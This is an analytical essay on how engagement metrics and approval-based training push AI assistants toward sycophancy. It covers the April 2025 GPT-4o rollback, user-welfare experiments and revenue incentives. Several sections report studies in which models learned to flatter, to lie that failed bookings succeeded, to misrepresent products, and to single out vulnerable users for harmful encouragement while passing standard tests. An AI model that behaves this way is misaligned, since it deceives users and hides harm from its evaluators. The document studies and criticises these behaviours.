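Memory can make a model more agreeable after training. Training itself can make the model more agreeable with every user at once, if the developer rewards answers that people like or that bring them back. Developers have a strong reason to try this when their models are equally capable, because a model that is more pleasant to talk to can then win users.

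### How a metric changes a model

Engagement is measured use, such as messages sent or days returned. A developer can count it every hour. User welfare, meaning how well off people are by their own considered judgment, is much harder to measure. Companies therefore tend to steer by engagement, and the process runs in a loop:

1. The product team chooses a metric, such as the share of users who come back the next day.
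2. Researchers use ratings, return visits and similar signals to train the model or to choose among candidate versions.
3. The model shifts toward the kinds of answer that score well.
4. The metric rises, and the team takes this as proof that the model has improved.

Suppose someone asks an assistant about a plan to quit their job and open a café. Answer A, which points out that the rent would use up the profits, has a long-run value of 8 to the user and a 60 percent chance of bringing them back the next day. Answer B, which praises the idea and offers to design a menu, has a value of 6 and a 65 percent chance of a return visit. Training on return visits selects B. Among a million such users, B brings back 50,000 more people the next day than A but provides two million fewer points of value.

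The extra visits don't make up for the loss. If every visit has the same chance of leading to another, users who get answers like B make 2.86 visits on average and gain 17.1 points in total, while users who get answers like A make 2.5 visits and gain 20. The developer sees only the 14 percent increase in visits. If it could measure value and include it in the reward, A would earn the higher reward whenever each point of value counted for more than 2.5 percentage points of return rate.

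In many conversations, pleasing users and helping them go together, because people come back to an assistant that fixed their spreadsheet. The harm comes from cases where users prefer the worse answer, and it can happen without anyone wanting to exploit them.

### Why a longer session can be a worse one

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a company can misread what users want while sincerely trying to make them happy. It compares the company to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of chips. The guest may want more, or may hope someone will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely refill it.

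In their model, written with social media in mind, a user has a considered self and an impulsive self, and takes in one item after another. Each item is worth v on average to the considered self and uses up time worth W elsewhere. After each item, the considered self wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self can still keep the session going, with probability p after each item. A session therefore has two parts, the items the user is glad of and the items the user merely fails to resist:

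expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table works this out for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| One step further | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

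A company that sees only session length can't distinguish the second row from the fourth. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform changes only p, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. Engagement rises until that point, and then the user abruptly stops using the platform. Engagement is a better guide to benefit when content that is harder to put down is also more valuable, because session length and benefit can then rise together for a while before they diverge.

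For an assistant, an item is one more exchange. An answer that ends by offering to do something else probably raises p, while one that solves the problem may end the session. In the model, users foresee how a visit will go and stay away if it isn't worth it, but people who overestimate the benefit could end up worse off than if they had never opened the app.

Kleinberg and colleagues don't model competitors, but a good competitor would raise W, the value of the user's alternative. If W rises from 1 to 1.5 in the table's example, the longest session the platform can get by raising p falls from 10 items to about 6.7. Competition therefore protects users to some extent, but not if the rival has made its own assistant just as hard to stop using.

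### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two explanations it published, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

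The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the training system scores them, and high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

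The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who had spent time with the model said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

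By Sunday, April 27, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. Afterward it promised to treat behavior and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is testers' judgment. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let volunteers try some models early.

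Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Four of them said that users of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If they are right, the company overruled a more specific warning than it has acknowledged.

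The rollback didn't fully solve the problem, because the March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Engagement goals inside OpenAI

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told The New York Times that this was controversial because researchers had until then judged their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important metric.

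*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred. Early versions with a lot of this training improved little on tests of science or reasoning but did far better than expected in the votes on LM Arena. One person who had worked on the model described the effect on daily users as a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using the method despite earlier warnings from some staff that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

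A developer can evidently climb LM Arena's leaderboard by making its model more likable, even if the model is no better at the tasks users give it. The gaps between developers there may be closing partly because they have all become better at pleasing voters.

The pressure grew after August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, a model less agreeable than GPT-4o. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. In December, chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. He asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and named reaching the top of LM Arena as a target. ChatGPT still missed the company's goal of a billion weekly users by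 the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

OpenAI says its aim is "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told The New York Times that the company watches whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI also told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and testing, and that it has changed its training to keep that feedback from having too much influence. It reports that an October 2025 update cut the share of responses that fell short of its mental health guidelines by 65 percent.

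Returning users are some evidence of usefulness, so the first answer is partly reasonable. But HH also brought people back, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, which some users had become very attached to. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* reports that officials said in internal meetings that this was partly because the model's risks were hard to contain.

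### Models that mislead only some users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training on approval could lead a model to manipulate and deceive users, not just flatter them. They started with a small safety-trained model, Llama 3 8B, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. They then trained the model on those ratings and repeated the process.

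Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, a travel-booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model increasingly claimed that the booking had gone through. In another, users asked for support with problems such as drug use, and the model began to encourage the harmful behavior in users who rewarded it for doing so.

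In a further experiment, only 2 percent of the simulated users seeking support would reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognize these users from details in their background and encouraged their worst impulses, while giving everyone else sound advice. A developer that looked only at averages would have missed this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference from the original model, because they contained few of the cues that triggered the behavior.

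Williams and colleagues used simulated users designed to reward bad advice, but they point to a simultaneous study by Wen and colleagues, which found in an experiment with people that training on human approval can teach models to mislead their evaluators. The GPT-4o incident then showed that real users' ratings could make a widely used model more sycophantic. It didn't show a model singling out vulnerable users, because that version of GPT-4o flattered almost everyone. That is why users complained immediately, and a model that flattered only the most vulnerable might have stayed in use much longer.

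### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025), Stanford researchers El and Zou tested what happens when the people who use a model train it to beat a competitor. They simulated three contests. The model wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon in the first, campaign speeches based on the biographies of candidates for Congress in the second, and social media posts about news articles in the third. They instructed the model to stay faithful to the source each time.

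For every product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Twenty audience members, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways:

- **Rejection fine-tuning** discards the losing message and trains the model to produce more like the winner, including the reasoning that led to it.
- **Text feedback** does the same and also trains the model to predict the audience's comments, so that it can learn which parts of a message worked.

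They applied both methods to two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested the results on 1,024 new items per contest. The table shows how far each trained model's win rate against its untrained version rose above 50 percent, and how often GPT-4o judged messages deceptive. For sales, deception means misrepresenting the product, and for elections and social media it means adding figures that weren't in the source.

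| Contest and model | Extra wins, rejection (points) | Extra wins, text feedback (points) | Deceptive before training | After rejection | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.1 | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +6.3 | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +2.4 | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.2 | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
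| Social media, Qwen | +5.4 | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.8 | +2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in every row but the last. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the listing gave no material, and another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist language in the speeches rose from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to about 25 percent for Llama. Posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts also became slightly more common, but stayed below 2 percent.

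The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff look neater than it was by pairing gains and harms from different training runs. The 6.3 percent gain in sales and the 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods, and the method that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent. In the election figures, the 4.9-point gain in votes is Llama's, but the 22.3 percent rise in disinformation is Qwen's, and Qwen gained 2.4 points in that run. Only the social media figures, a 7.5-point gain with 188.6 percent more disinformation, come from the same run.

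The largest limitation is the audience, whose members had personalities based largely on film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and couldn't look anything up. Real customers can return a misdescribed product and leave a bad review. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the models won at least as often on average. Misrepresentation rose again, by 18 percent, as did populism, by 19 percent. But disinformation in the speeches didn't change on average, and dangerous encouragement fell by 6 percent.

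El and Zou checked one result with people. Thirty-eight participants compared product descriptions from Llama before and after text-feedback training, and chose the trained version 520 times out of 925, or 56 percent. This closely matches the simulation and shows that the training made the pitches more persuasive to humans, though not that they would still prefer the trained version after learning which claims were false.

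The cause of the deception is also less certain than the title suggests. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by half although it won almost no additional customers, so some of the increase may come from the extra training itself. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate that effect from the effect of training for approval. The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can erode honesty even when the model is instructed to be honest, but weak evidence about how much honesty would erode in a real market.

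### What developers can change in training, and what it costs

OpenAI's first promise after the incident was to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A developer could ask people weeks later whether they regret following the assistant's advice, and reward answers like A in the café example. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Position* but explain why it is hard. Someone who had 60 conversations in a month may give 60 quick ratings but only one answer about how the month went, and the developer can't easily tell which conversation deserves the credit. The surveys also cost money, and leading models go out of date so quickly that many buyers may have switched to another model before a three-month follow-up is finished. If the ratings work, the developer also loses B's additional visits, while a rival may still be getting them.

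A sycophancy test that can block a release works faster. The developer gives each candidate model a set of flawed plans and false claims, counts how often it endorses them, and rejects any version above a fixed limit. Developers can afford to build such a test, since Anthropic had one in 2022. Acting on the results can be harder, because the developer may have to delay a launch or abandon a version that is better at coding, as OpenAI would have had to do to return to a version from before its March update. The pressure to launch can also be strong. In December 2025, OpenAI executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its release, according to Low's reprint of the Journal's story. A test also needs to include users who seem dependent or easily led, or it will miss the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

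Developers can also clean the training data. Williams and colleagues had a second model remove conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. This often helped, but developers must pay to check every conversation, and in most settings the second model removed a large fraction of them. In the booking experiment, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but it began talking users out of their trips instead. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce harmful advice, even when they made up to three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer who used this measure could wrongly conclude that it had worked.

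A company that lets customers train its models can refuse some jobs. When El and Zou tried to repeat their experiment on GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's training service, the service rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks. The developer loses a sale each time it refuses, and customers can still train an open-weight model themselves.

Anderson and colleagues propose that developers offer at least one mode that they train and test for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether they wanted an assistant to carry out a task, think it through with them or challenge them like a coach. The assistant would have to explain why it disagreed, and users could overrule it. A developer would lose less engagement this way than by changing the default for everyone, because only people who asked for criticism would get more of it. But the mode would probably do the least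 for people who most want to hear that they are right, since they have little reason to turn it on.

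## Whether users want flattering assistants and whether they are harmed

Making a model more flattering gains a developer customers only if people like being flattered, and people can like flattery even if it harms them. Researchers have run randomized experiments on whether users like flattery and whether it harms them, and the answers depend heavily on what people use the assistant for.

### What people prefer

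Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked about 1,500 American adults to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included splitting money with a stranger, choosing between savings and a stock fund, and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone and others after talking to one of two chatbots for about three minutes. The ordinary chatbot had instructions meant to make it about as agreeable as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one also had instructions to help participants feel confident in their leaning. Sixty-two percent of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 percent of the more sycophantic chatbot's.

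Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less, rating it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, though this difference could be due to chance. The underlying model mattered more. Half the conversations ran on GPT-5.2 and half on the older GPT-4o. Participants rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful and were about 5 percentage points more likely to ask for it again.

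People seem to want approval more when they talk about their own quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a live-chat experiment in which 800 people described a real past conflict to a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got approval rated the quality of the answers 9 percent higher and their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13 percent higher. They also trusted it 8 to 9 percent more.

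These results are compatible because the experiments compared flattering chatbots with very different alternatives. An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), quotes the chatbots' instructions. One had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People can prefer approval to condemnation and still find it excessive when a chatbot flatters them more than ChatGPT does. Neither experiment tested a chatbot slightly more candid than today's, the comparison a developer would need before deciding to reduce flattery.

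Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested several levels of a related trait, "relationship-seeking". Models with this trait joke, express simulated emotion, claim experiences of their own and show interest in the user. The researchers strengthened or weakened the trait with a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal calculations. This gave five versions of one model, from cold and formal (−1) to intensely friendly (+1), with the unmodified model at 0. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

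Appeal peaked at 0.5 and fell when the model became even friendlier. On average, participants rated the friendly versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but no more helpful. The difference in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. A developer that compared the versions for only a day would therefore greatly overestimate how much its regular users value a friendlier model.

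Developers seem to be moving toward the level of relationship-seeking that users find most appealing. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a setting of 0.28, which is still below the most appealing level, so developers could attract users by making their models somewhat warmer.

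Agreement with users shows no such rise. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including models released in 2026. All raised more supporting than opposing arguments, but with no significant trend since 2024. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. This comparison covers only a model's first reply to a stranger about a fairly impersonal choice, so it would miss agreement that builds through memory or a long conversation.

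Some users dislike flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. People complained about praise at the start of answers and described ways to test for it, such as proposing a bad business idea to see whether the model objected. But others wanted affirmation, especially people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. Forum posts can't show how common each group is. If both are large, developers with equally capable models could divide the market by offering either blunt or comforting assistants.

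### Effects on decisions

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, flattery would do harm if it pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, so that people who leaned opposite ways ended up further apart. The table shows how far apart their final choices were, calculated from the paper's estimates and measured in standard deviations of choices made without a chatbot.

| Advice before deciding | Gap between opposite-leaning groups |
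|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 |

Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the groups 0.22 standard deviations closer, about a fifth of the original gap. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the groups would move apart. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap almost unchanged.

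Convergence doesn't always mean better decisions, since many of the tasks have no correct answer. In the tasks that have one, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Part of the convergence may also come from three tasks with only two options, where confusion alone would bring the groups together. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' certainty instead of their choices in those three tasks, the overall convergence fell to 0.13.

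Slanted advice can still help because it contains information. More than a third of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the participant's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than those who used it less, which fits this explanation.

### Effects on quarrels

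Advice about personal conflicts looks more harmful. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people who got approval rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who got disapproval, and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The researchers also ran two experiments in which people imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. The effects were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points for feeling in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 50 percent of those who got approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who got disapproval.

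The live chats don't show that approval led people to the wrong conclusion, because the researchers chose ambiguous disputes and nobody established who was at fault. They also had no group that made up its mind without a chatbot, so in Cheng and colleagues' experiments the approving chatbot may have made people surer of themselves, the disapproving one may have made them less sure, or both. Without such a group, Conlon and Schwardmann would have found only that the more flattering of their two chatbots left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the other did (see the table above), and they might have concluded that AI advice makes people more extreme.

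If people discount the flattery they expect, the disapproving chatbot probably had the larger effect. The approving one endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, so its answers would have been familiar, while condemnation would have been a surprise. But some evidence suggests that people don't discount flattery enough in personal matters. In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues reported that participants called the approving chatbot objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. When the researchers told some people that advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person, those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

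The topic matters too. A person choosing between savings and stocks has little pride at stake, and the chatbot has the same facts as the user. In a quarrel, the chatbot gets only the user's side. The approving chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Part of the harm is an externality because it falls on the person who never gets an apology, and the user may remain satisfied with the advice.

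Commercial models often give this kind of approval. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that, on general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48 percent more often than human advisers did. The paper also found that models sided with 51 percent of Reddit posters whom the community had judged to be at fault. This is weaker evidence, because the models had to give a verdict alone and every poster in the sample had been judged at fault, so a model that chose its verdicts at random would have scored about the same.

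### Loneliness and dependence

Heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier than light users, but this doesn't show that chatbots make people lonely, because loneliness can also lead people to use chatbots. To separate cause from effect, researchers have to assign chatbot use at random.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own. Voice users ended slightly less lonely and slightly less dependent than text users. The effects on loneliness were only 0.03 or 0.04 points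 on a scale from 1 to 4.

Even these comparisons don't rest purely on random assignment, because the analysis adjusts for how long people talked each day, which the assigned format affected. Voice users averaged about 6 minutes a day and text users 4.4.

The trial's more worrying findings are correlations. People who talked to the chatbot for longer ended up lonelier, spent less time with other people and became more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so something else in their lives could have caused both the long conversations and the loneliness. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all helped or harmed them.

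Kirk and colleagues assigned warmth at random, so they can say more about its effects. After four weeks, people with friendly versions did not differ from people with cold ones in loneliness, social connection, anxiety, depression or general well-being. But they scored 6 points higher, on a 100-point scale, both for sadness when conversations ended and for wanting AI companionship in the future.

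The researchers also looked for people who increasingly wanted the conversations while enjoying them less, a pattern found in addiction. About 23 percent fit this description. The researchers estimate that one more person developed the pattern for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one. For people who also discussed personal problems instead of politics, it was one in every 11. Giving the model access to earlier chats made little difference to attachment, although participants clearly noticed that the model had this access.

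People who discussed personal problems with the model for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics with it, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal conversations may not have harmed them, because compared with people who had talked to the model only once, the personal group hadn't changed and the politics group had improved. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month.

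Companion apps relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion helped more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion, though the people who texted each other had first met briefly in person. In a six-week study of college students, a companion designed to support wellness improved their well-being.

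The findings on longer use look less encouraging, but they are mostly correlational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained companionship with AI predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a study in which users with few friends offline were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for company, and those who did had lower well-being. An app could make someone less lonely for an evening but lonelier after a year if it replaced time with friends. The short experiments can't show whether this happens.

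### Two weeks without AI

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 sites. About 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT mostly to get things done, and only 3 percent of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

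The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 46th. They also saw people in person more often. Their working time, mood and broader well-being didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered a follow-up survey.

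Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI, such as recipes or ideas for work. If that is the cause, an assistant that never flattered anyone would have the same effect, because it would still be easier to ask than a colleague. Competition wouldn't solve the problem either, since a better assistant would give people even less reason to ask each other.

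The result needs confirmation. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who had given up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. More of the two-week group completed the final survey (86 percent, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group), although the estimates were similar after the researchers adjusted for this. The study also included only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, so it left out those who value it most.

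### What the $172 billion estimate measures

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated it by asking 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. From the share who refused each amount, the researchers estimated that the average user would need $124.50 a month. With 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in a July 2025 survey. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the estimated worldwide consumer revenue of the main AI companies in 2025.

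A minority of users account for most of that value. The median user would give up AI for about $11 a month, and if everyone valued it at the median, the total would be about $16 billion. But 12 percent refused even $500, and the researchers capped each user's value at that amount, so the true total could be higher. Nobody in the survey received money or lost access, though, and people don't always do what they say they would.

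The question was also about one person giving up AI while everyone else kept it. Suppose 100 students are graded against each other and all use AI for their coursework. Each might want $50 a month to stop alone, because they would fall behind, so the method would put AI's value to the class at $5,000 a month. But if all the students stopped together, their ranking might not change and nobody would lose anything. If each had been paying $20 a month for a subscription, the class would then be $2,000 a month better off.

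Some of the value of AI at work could be like this, and about half of those surveyed used AI for work. But much of the value surely isn't, because a clear explanation of a tax form is useful whether or not the neighbors have one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not try to separate these kinds of value, and they note that their estimate leaves out wider costs and benefits, including "digital addiction".

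The amount people demand to give up AI can also hide harm to themselves. Someone who craves conversations they no longer enjoy would ask a high price to give them up, and the estimate would include that price as a benefit. Someone who hasn't noticed that they see less of their friends wouldn't ask for less because of it. The estimate is good evidence that many people find AI very useful, but it can't show how much of the value would remain if assistants were less flattering. It also can't show how much users would lose by changing developers, because respondents put a price on giving up every tool at once. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude didn't differ significantly in how much they valued AI.

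### Which groups and uses show harm

Current assistants appear to help on average with everyday decisions that carry little personal stake, despite their flattery. The evidence of harm is stronger for people seeking advice about a quarrel, although no experiment has compared an ordinary assistant with no advice. Regular users who treat AI as a tool may become a little lonelier. People who use a friendly model for emotional conversations can become attached to it without their mental health improving, at least over a month.

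Much less is known about the people most likely to be badly hurt. Fang and colleagues found that participants who became attached easily tended to end up lonelier, and that those who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent, but these were exploratory correlations. Noshin and colleagues describe users who seek affirmation because of trauma or isolation. These users may get real comfort from it, but they may also have nobody else to tell them when the model is wrong. Less is known about children too, because the main trials recruited adults. In a survey cited by *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 12 percent of 1,060 teenagers had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support.

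Trials of this size also can't detect rare, severe harms. Kirk and colleagues point to lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users. If a model caused a severe crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 participants would most likely include no such case. Among ChatGPT's billion weekly users, the same rate would mean 100,000 people.

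## How subscriptions, usage fees and advertising reward different behavior

How a developer makes money affects whether it gains from a longer conversation. An extra message can lose money under one revenue model and make money under another, so two developers with equally good AI models may have different incentives to keep people talking.

### What one more message earns

Suppose 100 extra messages cost $1 to serve. The prices and costs in this comparison are invented.

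| Revenue model | Extra revenue | Extra cost | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat monthly subscription | $0 | $1 | −$1 |
| Token fees | $1.50 | $1 | +$0.50 |
| Advertising | $2 | $1 | +$1 |

If an assistant suggests at 2 a.m. that a user go to bed, and the user sends 100 fewer messages, a developer that charges a flat subscription saves $1, while one that sells advertising loses $1. A drawback of the flat subscription is that the developer also saves money by using a cheaper model for hard questions or skipping a second check of an answer.

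A subscription still rewards keeping the user for another month. If a $20 plan costs $5 a month to serve, each renewal is worth $15. A hundred extra messages that cost $1 to serve pay for themselves if they raise the chance of renewal by more than 6.7 percentage points. A developer can therefore want people to form a habit even though each extra message adds to its costs. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update almost ten months before it put any ads in ChatGPT, so that kind of mistake doesn't require advertising.

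Token fees can reward needless length. Suppose a developer charges $15 per million tokens and spends $10 to supply them. A concise agent finishes a programming job in a million tokens and earns the developer $5. An agent that keeps restating its plan uses two million tokens and earns the developer $10, while the customer's bill doubles to $30. Customers who run the same job on two models will notice the difference, but many never make that comparison. The incentive disappears when the developer's chips are fully booked, because it could sell the wasted capacity to another customer.

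### Paying for results

Under outcome pricing, the customer pays only when the job succeeds. The developer pays for every token, so it has no reason to use more than the job needs. But the two sides have to agree on what counts as success, and each can exploit the definition.

Suppose a shop pays an AI developer $1 for every complaint its agent resolves. A proper answer costs the developer 50 cents and always solves the problem. A link to a help page costs 10 cents, but only half the people who get one give up, and the rest come back. If the shop counts a complaint as resolved when the chat ends, the developer makes 90 cents by sending the link and 50 cents by answering properly. If the shop pays only when the person stays away for a week, the developer makes an average of 40 cents by sending the link, so the proper answer is more profitable. But if 70 percent of people give up, the average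 for the link rises to 60 cents, which makes it more profitable than the proper answer.

The developer can also choose which complaints its agent handles. If a difficult complaint costs $3 to resolve, the developer loses $2 on it, so it has a reason to have the agent pass such complaints to the shop's staff.

The shop can cheat too, by handling the easy complaints itself or by denying that the agent resolved one. If it wrongly disputes one success in five, the developer's profit on a proper answer falls from 50 cents to 30. Outcome pricing therefore works best when both sides can see the result, such as a payment arriving or a program passing agreed tests. Even then, it can harm outsiders. A developer that earns a fee for every debt its agent collects has a reason to let the agent frighten debtors, who have no say in the contract.

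A sales commission is a fee for a result, paid by someone other than the user. If an airline pays the owner of a travel assistant for each ticket the assistant sells, the owner earns the same whether or not the ticket suits the traveler. Advertising can create a similar conflict of interest.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT had ads, Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT could prioritize sponsored content as part of ad strategy* reported, citing The Information, that OpenAI staff were discussing ways to build ads into its answers. OpenAI announced a different design on January 16, 2026. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would be separate from answers and would not influence them, and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

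ChatGPT began showing ads on February 9 to logged-in American adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). More expensive plans have none. By August 31, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October 21, when ads reached 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

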